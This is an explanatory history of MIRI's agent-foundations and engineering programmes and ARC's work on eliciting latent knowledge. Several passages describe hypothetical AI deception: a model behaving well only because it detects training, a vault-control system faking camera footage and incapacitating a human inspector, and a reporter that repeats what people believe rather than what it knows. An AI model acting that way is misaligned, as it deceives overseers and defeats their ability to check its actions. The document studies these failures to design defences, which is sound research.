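# MIRI's withdrawal from agent-foundations research and ARC's change of theory agenda, 2020–2026

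## Before 2020: two groups and two aims for alignment theory

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Two small nonprofits in Berkeley, California, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out to solve it mainly through theory. In 2020 MIRI announced that an engineering programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. It turned to policy and public communication in 2023, and in 2024 it closed its team for mathematical research on idealised agents. ARC began with the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Since 2025 it has worked on a conjecture about estimating a network's behaviour from its weights at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. How to interpret these changes depends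 on what each group was originally trying to do.

Some definitions of an aligned system are more demanding than others. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's first technical agenda, reserved the word for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a paper from outside both groups, addresses only how to create agents that behave as the user intends. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, presented it in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021) as an organisation for "intent alignment" research, but his working target was narrower still. He wanted to avoid what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives the people running it and resists their attempts to correct it. A system could meet that target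 and still serve a user with terrible intentions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Nate Soares, its executive director from 2015, wrote the 2014 agenda with Benya Fallenstein, and the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote the agenda's best-known successor. According to TIME, Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and was a principal architect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's rankings of its answers. He left in 2021 to set up ARC, so the pre-2020 work on ARC's side of this history is by Christiano and his collaborators, some of whom were at MIRI. He wrote a technical report for MIRI in 2014 and a paper with Fallenstein in 2015.

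### Why start with theory

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the shape of the formula, a set of training examples, and a "loss", a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on those examples. Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many steps the network performs well. Developers don't choose the computation that the final weights carry out, and it is hard to work out from the weights.

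The loss constrains a model's computation only through the training examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first report, described two models that give the same answers on every training example and different answers elsewhere. Their loss is identical, so it is not obvious which of them gradient descent would find. Nate Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) explained the same worry by analogy with evolution. Natural selection optimised human genomes for reproduction and produced brains that want ice cream and invent birth control. Training could likewise push hard towards one target and produce a system that internally pursues another.

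*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which began as a series of posts in 2018, uses a simplified example to show why more testing helps less than one might hope. Suppose a program should print 1 forever, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. Some programs of a given length print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain of a program by watching it, an observer must wait as long as the slowest of these takes to print its first 0. That waiting time is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows with program length faster than any computable function. Averaging over all programs of the same length does not help, because their number grows only exponentially, too slowly to offset the longest wait.

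The bound covers arbitrary programs, but gradient descent does not pick programs arbitrarily, so the bound proves nothing about any particular network. It does show that a good test record must be backed by an argument about what happens inside the network. Both groups wanted such an argument, partly because test results would be misleading under deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training because it detects that it is being trained and would act differently elsewhere.

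### MIRI's aim: better concepts

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what it means for an idealised agent to reason, decide and have goals. Soares and Fallenstein argued that confidence in a smarter-than-human system requires understanding precisely what problem the system solves and why this particular system solves it. They proposed to start at once on the first question, which is theoretical. The second has to wait until someone has a design for such a system.

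MIRI wanted a theory of general intelligence equivalent to the one Claude Shannon gave for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. Shannon answered this objection in 1950 by describing chess as a search through a branching tree of moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but practical chess programs approximate it, and without that idea nobody could say why a given shortcut deserves trust. Soares and Fallenstein granted that in many fields working machines have come before the theory of them. But they claimed that where mistakes can kill people, certain insights have to come first, and that ordinary AI research might not supply them, since a poorly understood system could still be powerful.

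MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced the agenda in December 2014. In July 2016, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the institute planned to spend about half of its researchers' time on a second agenda, on aligning machine-learning systems, and named the first "Agent Foundations" to distinguish the two. From 2017, MIRI also looked for a basis for AI other than gradient descent.

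These projects shared the aim of deconfusion, MIRI's word for making a muddled concept clear enough to reason about without contradiction. Soares defined it informally as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not say what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation. A student today can, because Georg Cantor and others worked out coherent concepts that people can teach. Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming", as applied to an AI system, were still as poorly understood as infinity was around 1700.

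Demski and Garrabrant's central case is an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They start with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. The standard theory of rational choice fits him well. Its most general form, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. Emmy, their other character, lives inside her environment. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot store a full model of it, and her own choice is one of the facts about it.

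The usual way to choose between actions is to compare the expected payoff given each one, but this can fail when an agent can predict its own choice. For example, Emmy may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and she cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to know that she will not take the ten, the probability of that action is zero, and the expected payoff given that action is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

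The problem is stranger when the program uses logic instead of probability. Take a program that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P has a proof, the program finds it given enough time and takes the five. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the program did not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can verify this reasoning. Löb's theorem (1955) states that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. So P does have a proof, and the program always takes the five if its search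 is long enough. A longer search would not change this choice, because the reasoning is valid.

Deconfusion here would mean an account of "what would happen if I took the ten" that still makes sense when the agent can prove that it won't. Nobody had such an account in 2018. Demski and Garrabrant said they did not expect real AI systems to lose money in this way, or future developers to write those systems in formal logic. They took the failure as a sign that the basic concepts of agency are the wrong ones, and compared their work to science rather than engineering.

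Even sympathetic readers were unsure how such an insight would make an actual AI system safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, collected four answers from published and informal sources. The modest one is that the research has useful by-products. The second, called deconfusion, is that nobody can align powerful AI while the concepts stay muddled. The other two are stronger forms of the second. One is that a precise theory would let people build, from the ground up, at least one advanced system they understand. The other is that the theory would let them predict the behavior of any advanced system, including a black box trained by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim compared these two to "there exists" and "for all" in logic. The difference matters in practice because, if the most powerful systems are trained by gradient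 descent, a theory that explains only some other kind of system helps only if developers choose to build that kind.

### Christiano's aim: a method that nobody can break

Christiano took gradient descent as given and looked for a better way to use it. In early 2021 he described his goal as a training method that is competitive enough that developers have no strong economic reason to avoid it, and for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. This is worst-case research, because one such story is enough to reject a method, even if the story is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues later described the procedure as a game between two roles, which one person can play alone.

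1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a possible way for the trained model or its human overseers to work, in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder spells out the good behaviour that the strategy should produce in that case.
4. The breaker looks for a bad behaviour that would do equally well in training, so that the strategy might produce it instead.

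If the breaker succeeds, the builder repairs the strategy or drops it, and a new round starts. If the breaker finds nothing, the builder fills in more detail, which gives the breaker more to attack.

One of Christiano's rounds began with training on human judgment. A model predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI system picks the plan whose video they would rate highest. In the failure story, the model understands the world better than its raters. Some plan takes control of the cameras by steps no human would notice and makes them show convincing false footage, which people rate higher than the video of any honest outcome. Christiano did not know whether this would ever happen, but he could find no contradiction in the story, and under his rules that was enough to count the method as failing.

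The breaker's stories can fail too. Against a later proposal, which asked for models that humans can understand, Christiano imagined an AI system that predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms. He then noticed that this story fails because of the same problem Emmy faces: no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that same computer. But a version of the story in which the system uses a coarser, still alien model of the world still worked.

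Christiano liked working with pen and paper because thinking up one way for an algorithm to fail is faster than finding out how it usually behaves. The method also does not depend on guessing what future networks will look like. He conceded that real networks would never be as tidy as the ones in his stories, but argued that a safety method that fails on simple kinds of reasoning is unlikely to work on messy ones. The method's weaker point is the word "plausible". One reader objected that the same story, that nobody fully controls what a trained model learns, defeats every proposal. Christiano answered that he meant a description of how something bad actually happens, not a general worry. He also pointed to early cryptography, where researchers worked with informal stories about leaked secrets before they had exact definitions.

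He put the chance of finding a strategy that looks unbreakable at 25 to 50 per cent. He thought it about as likely that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter.

### What would count as success or failure

MIRI aimed to help future developers think clearly about what they were building. Christiano aimed to find an algorithm, which would be followed by practical work that he expected to take far more resources than the theory. He also saw a second way to succeed. If every proposal failed in a similar way, the failure stories might combine into an argument that worst-case alignment is impossible, or at least reveal the central hard case.

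Failure is easier to see in his programme, at least for single proposals, because each is rejected for a stated reason. Failure of the whole search would be weaker evidence than it seems. A worst-case search rejects a method for even one far-fetched weakness, though that method might work well on the networks people actually train. The search could therefore find nothing even if alignment turned out to be manageable in practice.

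It is hard to name a result that would have refuted the agent-foundations programme. Soares could point to achievements such as logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved, but he admitted that the case for their relevance rested mostly on abstract argument, with little to demonstrate it. Time was a clearer measure. MIRI needed its concepts before someone built AI systems of human-level generality, so its judgment of its own progress depended on forecasts about the rest of the field as well as on the mathematics.

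The two aims also rested on different expectations about how powerful AI would arrive. Soares thought it quite possible that developers would get there by brute optimisation, with little understanding, and that a system built on principles like those of 2018 would be too opaque to align even after large gains in robustness. On that view, theory had to reach developers early enough to change what they built. Christiano assumed that developers would keep training large networks whatever theorists said, and this gave him some hope. Modern machine learning uses simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at scale, and he thought an alignment method might do the same.

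They also differed on how much of the work to leave to AI. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought people could not safely delegate them to AI, and they would let early AI systems take over other research only once there was good reason to trust the results. Christiano had come to believe that people could use AI assistants to judge work beyond their own ability, and several of the proposals he tested for flaws depended on this being true.

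## 2017–2020: MIRI's engineering programme and what it said had failed

MIRI's engineering programme began with its senior staff coming to think, in early 2017, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability, might well arrive sooner than they had assumed. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI cited the money and talent entering the field, the laboratories that openly named AGI as their goal, and AlphaGo, a Go program that had gone in a few months from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest. The researchers did not agree on a date, and collectively they still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But the shift was large enough to change which research seemed likely to be useful in time.

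MIRI decided to spend 2017 on some very preliminary new research directions, which it would keep private at first, and to continue its work on agent foundations. It gave lower priority to the agenda on machine-learning systems that it had announced only in 2016. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI called that work less obviously tractable than its other agendas, and the researchers working on it moved to other projects.

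### What MIRI was trying to build

MIRI's *2018 Update*, which several staff members wrote and Soares signed, is the fullest public account of the programme. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had started on a forerunner about three years earlier. The update describes the work only in terms of three broad themes.

The most ambitious part of the programme was a search for new low-level foundations for optimisation. Gradient descent is useful because it is general, and the same procedure can train a network to label photographs or play Go. MIRI wanted a similarly general procedure whose products people could understand and direct from the start. It did not try to match machine learning on speed, cost or ease of use. Soares said the algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and guessed that most outsiders would see the work as only of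 academic interest.

MIRI also looked for parts of cognition that people could read as cognition, without going back to the handwritten symbolic rules of early AI. Programs built from such rules are easy to read but bad at tasks like recognising a face, while neural networks are good at such tasks but hard to read. The remaining theme was experiments on specific alignment problems that were "deeper" than any that researchers had yet put into a computational environment, though MIRI did not name them.

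Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language based on mathematical ideas, and the researchers often thought about it in terms of type theory. In a typed language, each part of a program has a type that describes what it accepts and returns, and the compiler rejects programs whose parts do not fit together. In stricter systems, a type can express a fact, such as that sorting a list leaves its length unchanged, and a program that compiles proves that fact. MIRI advertised this kind of feedback to recruits, saying that code either type-checks or it doesn't.

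Agent foundations had no such signal, and this affected hiring. Previously, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to find a rare sort of mathematician. It now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, so it could speed up the work by spending more. It raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the 2016 total, with about 42 per cent of that in cryptocurrency.

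Soares reported that nobody on the team expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would eventually provide a way to tackle the whole list of basic alignment problems. He cited as evidence the connections that kept appearing between separate strands of the work. While working mostly on the new directions, he had come across a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is about how an agent can justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Connections like this are a reasonable sign that a theory is promising, but only people inside the project could check them.

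### Research that stayed inside

MIRI also announced in the update that it would no longer publish by default. Most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason was that better concepts for alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of an insight that should be published widely. An ordinary program stores the square root of 2 as one rounded number, while a program that uses interval arithmetic returns a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows the true value lies between them. This makes computation safer but not faster. He contrasted it with probability theory, which cannot classify photographs by itself but which the people who developed machine learning relied on. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own results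 would resemble.

This argument is strongest if AGI is far away, because a new concept then has time to spread into ordinary AI research. Soares acknowledged that if AGI was close, MIRI's results were unlikely to influence it much except by being directly applied to deep learning. But his colleagues disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

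His other reasons were about how researchers work. Some reported that they flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms and at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that they gained much from it, since readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work. He compared his team's notes to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which most physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

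MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would have more trouble attracting and assessing new researchers, getting criticism from visitors and scholars elsewhere, and showing donors that its work deserved support. It would also do less to speed up other people's research, and would have to put effort into keeping secrets.

MIRI's research was already hard for outsiders to judge, and the policy made it almost impossible. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, written to help donors choose between charities, described even the published work as so abstract, and so dependent on belief in MIRI's long-term vision, that its quality was "hard to independently judge". Outsiders could read almost nothing about the unpublished work. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, described his technical work there in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* as thinking about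 various kinds of mathematics and implementing things. MIRI also warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so readers could not use it to judge the rest.

MIRI continued to raise money despite its secrecy. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and about $2 million from other donors before the winter, when it would normally have run a fundraiser. However, secrecy meant that fewer people could check its research. Soares argued, probably rightly, that few people would have benefited from seeing the early work, but those few included the people best placed to find a mistake in it.

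### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

The public record of the programme after 2018 consists mainly of Soares's own reports. MIRI (2019) said in its December fundraising post that it had added eight researchers in two years and would have a research team of 20 by February. It budgeted about $6.8 million for 2020 and planned to hire around ten more people by the end of 2021.

Soares wrote there that progress in 2019 had been slower than he expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress", by which he meant that he felt less confused each week. A typical advance was noticing that order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "greater than" or "comes before", was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He had expected more exciting results by then and was disappointed that so much time had gone into sorting out his own concepts. He still thought the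 team was on a productive track and would have such results before too long.

In December 2020, MIRI published its next strategy update (MIRI 2020), written by its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, with a statement from Soares. Soares wrote that the project to find a workable basis for alignable AI without gradient descent had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

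Soares did not know why the programme had failed. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, in which case a better team could succeed with the same ideas. The problem might be so hard that the ideas, even if sound, would need decades of work. Or the underlying theory might be flawed, in which case nobody should repeat the attempt. Because the code and intermediate results were private, readers could not narrow down these explanations.

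A shortage of money and the pandemic both look less likely as explanations. MIRI's spending rose from about $2.1 million in 2017 to a little over $7.4 million in 2020, so the programme did not run short of money. In March 2020 MIRI moved many of its researchers out of Berkeley to quieter, more rural places, and many of them found that they worked better there. Bourgon presented the decision to drop the 2017 directions as one result of their faster feedback.

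Part of Soares's argument for stopping was about speed. Alignment research has to succeed before AGI arrives, so a project moving too slowly to meet that deadline should make way for one with a real chance, even if the slow project would eventually succeed. This argument applies equally to all three causes, so Soares did not need to know which one was responsible. It depends on estimates of how soon AGI will come and how much work alignment requires, both of which Soares named. Short timelines, which had helped to start the programme in 2017, were part of the case for ending it in 2020.

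The weak point in Soares's argument is that MIRI had no better project to switch to. It described itself as regrouping, and its leaders were still as pessimistic as before about most other people's proposals. So Soares was comparing a slow programme with a search for something that might not exist. He could reply that rescuing the old work would have taken time from that search, but how much this matters depends on how likely the search was to succeed, and he gave no number for that.

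Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory and thought someone might rescue the projects, for example by finding and correcting an error in the team's approach. Some staff stayed on to try this, others moved to new experiments, and some left. MIRI considered hosting a wider mix of approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or continuing the theory in another form.

In 2019 Soares judged MIRI's progress by the feeling of becoming less confused, and he predicted that results would follow. When they did not come within the year, he stopped waiting. He had said that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, and one case does not show that the feeling is worthless. But the two reports do show that a researcher can have the feeling steadily, for a long time, in a programme he will soon abandon.

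### What the statement covered

Some readers took the announcement to mean that MIRI had abandoned agent foundations. One asked on the online forum LessWrong, *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, believing that MIRI had given up on its main approach. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member who had announced the 2018 update on the same forum in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), corrected this in a comment, writing that MIRI was scaling back the new directions, "not scaling back work on the set of projects linked to agent foundations". The questioner then replaced "agent foundations" with "understanding agency" in the post and added a link to the comment.

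The misunderstanding arose partly because the questioner used "agent foundations" for any research into what agency fundamentally is, while Bensinger used it for the problems in the 2014 agenda and in *Embedded Agency*. The questioner had a point under the broader definition, because MIRI had given up on the route to understanding agency that its leaders had found most promising.

MIRI's other announcements are consistent with Bensinger's account. In its newsletter, MIRI said it was scaling back the research described in its 2018 update, and in its summary for LessWrong it said the directions initiated in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI had pursued these directions alongside agent foundations from the beginning. When it started them, MIRI (2017) said it would also keep working on agent foundations, and a year later it still called agent foundations a major focus. In January 2024, MIRI described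 the engineering work as its primary focus from 2017 to 2020, and said it had supported both programmes on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

| Years | Engineering programme | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Starts as private, exploratory work | Continues, with some of the work public |
| 2018 | MIRI outlines its themes and recruits engineers | Demski and Garrabrant begin *Embedded Agency* |
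| 2019 | Soares reports slow but "steady" progress | Demski moves towards theories of learning |
| 2020 | Soares says it has "largely failed" | Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism appear |
| 2021–2022 | Small-scale support | Small-scale support, with an unchanged team size |

MIRI kept its agent foundations team after the 2020 statement and closed it only in 2024, but the failure still has some bearing on that work. Soares had presented the new directions as the same sort of problem approached from new angles, and had said that anyone unmoved by logical induction would probably be unmoved by the new work too. Both programmes aimed at deconfusion and relied on the researchers' own sense of whether they were achieving it. If the underlying theory failed, agent foundations might share the flaw, but if the problem was that MIRI managed its engineers badly, the failure has no consequences for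 the mathematics.

### The public work of 2020: Cartesian frames

Alongside the bad news, MIRI named two pieces of public research from that year as the most interesting. One was Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without first deciding where the agent ends and the world begins. The usual model has one agent and one environment that persist through time, with a fixed channel between them. Emmy, who lives inside her environment, has no such boundary given in advance. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts instead from a set $W$ of possible worlds. A frame over $W$ is a set of acts $A$, a set of environment states $E$, and a rule that gives a world $a \cdot e$ for each act $a$ and state $e$. One set of worlds has many frames, and each divides the world differently into a chooser and everything else.

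Their example is a driver choosing a road, where the worlds are numbers for how much she likes each outcome.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The table is an ordinary decision matrix, but the theory adds tools for comparing one table with another. Suppose the driver discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. Her new frame has an extra row, and a pair of functions called a morphism connects the old frame to the new one. One function, $g$, matches each old act to a new act. The other, $h$, matches each new environment state to an old one. The functions must satisfy $a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$ for every old act $a$ and new state $f$, where $\star$ is the new frame's rule. For example, the seaside road in sunshine is still worth 7 after the translation.

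Garrabrant and colleagues use morphisms to define when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a company. The same definition covers one person at two times, because someone who has made a commitment has fewer options than before and so counts as a subagent of her earlier self. Frames also give control a precise meaning. As *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) restates it, an agent controls a property if it can both ensure it and prevent it. With her two original roads, the driver does not control whether she gets at least 5. She can ensure it by taking the highway, but she cannot prevent it, because the seaside road is also worth at least 5 unless it rains.

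The theory does not solve Emmy's problem with the ten-dollar bill. Its most basic assumption is that the agent in a frame can choose freely among its acts, so an act the agent can prove it will not take is still a row in the table. MIRI was interested in the theory partly because Garrabrant derived a notion of time from it instead of assuming one. Demski and Garrabrant's puzzles arise when an agent bases its decision on a proof or prediction about that same decision, so the order of events is part of the difficulty.

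### The public work of 2020: infra-Bayesianism

The other piece, infra-Bayesianism, came from Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI who had come to alignment after a career in software. Appel, writing as Diffractor, described the theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* and credited Kosoy with almost all of the ideas.

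The theory deals with an agent that is smaller than its world. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which predicts everything, and shifts its confidence between them as evidence comes in. The standard guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is on the list, which is impossible for Emmy. Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only part of the truth, for instance that every second digit in a sequence is 0. Such a hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions with that property. The agent chooses the plan that does best in the worst case, as if an opponent named Murphy were picking the distribution, and assigns no probabilities within the set.

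One of their examples shows why a plain set of distributions is not enough. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments. In Copy, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

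Before the toss, the agent can see that it should say "tails" when the coin shows tails. If it also plans to say "heads" on heads, it expects 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, so its guarantee is 0.25. If it plans to say "tails" whatever happens, it expects 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. This is the better plan because its guarantee is 0.5.

Now the coin shows heads. If the agent forgets about the other branch, saying "heads" earns 1 or 0 depending on the environment, and so does saying "tails". The two answers look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To fix this, the agent keeps a record of what each environment would have contributed had the coin shown tails, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. With these amounts added back, the agent gets the same comparison as before the toss and says "tails". So each member of a hypothesis is a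 weighting of outcomes together with an offset. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points out that this offset distinguishes the theory from older work that represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions.

Murphy also helps with environments that predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize behind. Kosoy and Appel treat each possible prediction as a separate environment and add a rule that an agent who contradicts the prediction receives an infinite reward. Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so he never picks one in which the prediction is wrong. An agent who takes only the closed box therefore finds it full, and one who takes both finds it empty, so the worst-case rule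 recommends taking one. This simple version needs repair, and Kosoy and Appel found two ways to do it. Keeping the infinite reward makes the mathematics ugly but covers every problem of this kind. Replacing it with a reward of 1 at every later step is neater but covers fewer problems.

Other people could check, correct and extend this work, unlike the engineering programme. Appel's introduction now carries a note calling its notation obsolete and recommending Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applied the idea to a standard problem in learning theory, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. It replaced each machine's probability distribution with a set of distributions and proved limits on how much a learner loses by not knowing the set. It left open when a computer could run such a learner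 efficiently, a question that *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) took up for a closely related problem.

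## 2021–2022: ARC and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, the year after MIRI gave up on its engineering programme, ARC settled on the problem that became its main subject, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano published a report on it that December with Mark Xu of ARC and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. They started from his story of the AI system that fakes the camera footage. The system predicted that footage correctly, so something inside it must represent the takeover. They asked how to train such a system to tell people what it knows. The knowledge is "latent" because it is inside the model but does not show in its output.

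### The vault and the diamond

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so its owners build an AI system to run it. The system chooses plans as in Christiano's camera story. A model called the predictor forecasts the footage for each plan, and the vault carries out one whose footage people would rate highly.

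The owners can use plans they don't understand because they judge only the result, as shown on camera. One plan might stop the thief, while another might let the thief leave a fake diamond behind or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the videos look the same, the plans get the same rating, so the search doesn't favour the one that works.

The owners could add more cameras and have the cameras watch one another. Christiano and colleagues thought this was sensible but did not want to depend on it. A sophisticated enough plan might beat every sensor, including a person who visits the vault and writes up what she finds, since the system could incapacitate her and write the report itself. They also disliked that owners would need more and more sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

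ARC wanted the owners to be able to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. The owners could then reject any plan for which the answer is no, without finding out how the trick works.

The problem covers only questions that people understand and have a clear right answer to. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something, so they counted a training method as failing only if the trained model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer, and knew that the answer was wrong. The clearest case is a model that correctly predicts the visible effects of a theft while denying that the theft happened. They left borderline cases for later because every method they examined failed in indisputable ones. They also thought that answers to clear questions might be enough for safety, because if AI systems can keep people safe, people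 can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves.

### Two reporters with the same score

The simplest way to get answers is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state (the numbers it computes on the way to its predicted video) and answers questions in ordinary language. People cannot supply the right answers for plans that fool them, so they train the reporter on easier cases. For example, they might let a weak AI system run the vault, since everyone would notice its clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. They then hope that the reporter will answer the hard questions honestly too, which is reasonable because the predictor has already computed what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words.

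To look for a failure, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for how likely each value of a variable is given the variables that point to it. For example, "a thief gets in" might point to "the diamond is in the room", which points to "the camera shows a diamond". Someone who has seen the footage can reason backwards to the likely values of the other variables. The two nets contain different variables. The people's net has one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "abroad". The predictor's net might have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

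Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. To locate the diamond, it searches the points until it finds the right one, then checks whether that point is in the vault, in the bag or abroad. The human simulator takes only the videos and actions from the predictor's state, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each answers the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

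| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could detect | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the last case separates the two reporters, and the owners cannot usefully train on it because they write the labels themselves and would wrongly label it "yes". Labelling mistakes in the easier cases also favour the human simulator, because it copies them and the direct translator does not. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss, which is enough to reject the method under ARC's builder and breaker rules.

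Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same argument to a language model trained on questions whose answers its trainers know. On those questions, telling the truth and saying what the questioner believes earn the same score. If someone then asks for a superhuman insight, the model may just repeat their own opinions.

### Better training data

One way to improve the labels is to have the person who sets a trap label it. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. A human operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and attacks through number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. The operator, who knows about the attack, labels the case as tampering, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong.

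A reporter that imitates a more thorough person would still answer correctly, because it checks all hundred weaknesses and so agrees with every label a human operator could write. But it misses any attack that relies on something no person knows, such as a physical effect in the transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. The training data contain no such attack, because no human operator could think of one.

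The next step is to teach people more. AI assistants could do science very quickly and explain their findings, which the operators could use to set harder traps. Christiano had worked on proposals for training such assistants safely. For the sake of argument, he and his colleagues assumed that those proposals work and that the assistants are honest.

Their counterexample is that gradient descent may acquire knowledge with less computation than any process that ends in a human understanding it. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, but a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does might need far more computation to train. ARC wanted a solution to ELK that needs only slightly more computation than ordinary training, which limits how much the assistants can do. The predictor may therefore know things that the assistants cannot explain to people within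 that limit. A reporter that imitates the best-informed people possible within the limit would then answer every training question correctly but still miss tampering that depends on what those people don't know.

### When the model's concepts are not ours

If human science is too slow, people could try to acquire the predictor's knowledge directly. In a scheme called imitative generalisation, a computer searches for the change to people's beliefs that would let them predict the videos best. With those beliefs, people could operate the vault and label the results as well as the predictor could.

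However, the beliefs that predict best may not include diamonds, because the computer might discard variables such as "diamond" and "thief" in favor of others that predict the pixels better. People who adopted the new beliefs could say exactly what the camera will show, but not whether the diamond is in the room. None of ARC's ideas for better data worked in this harder case. The problem of matching the things that make up a model's picture of the world to the things that make up ours is called ontology identification.

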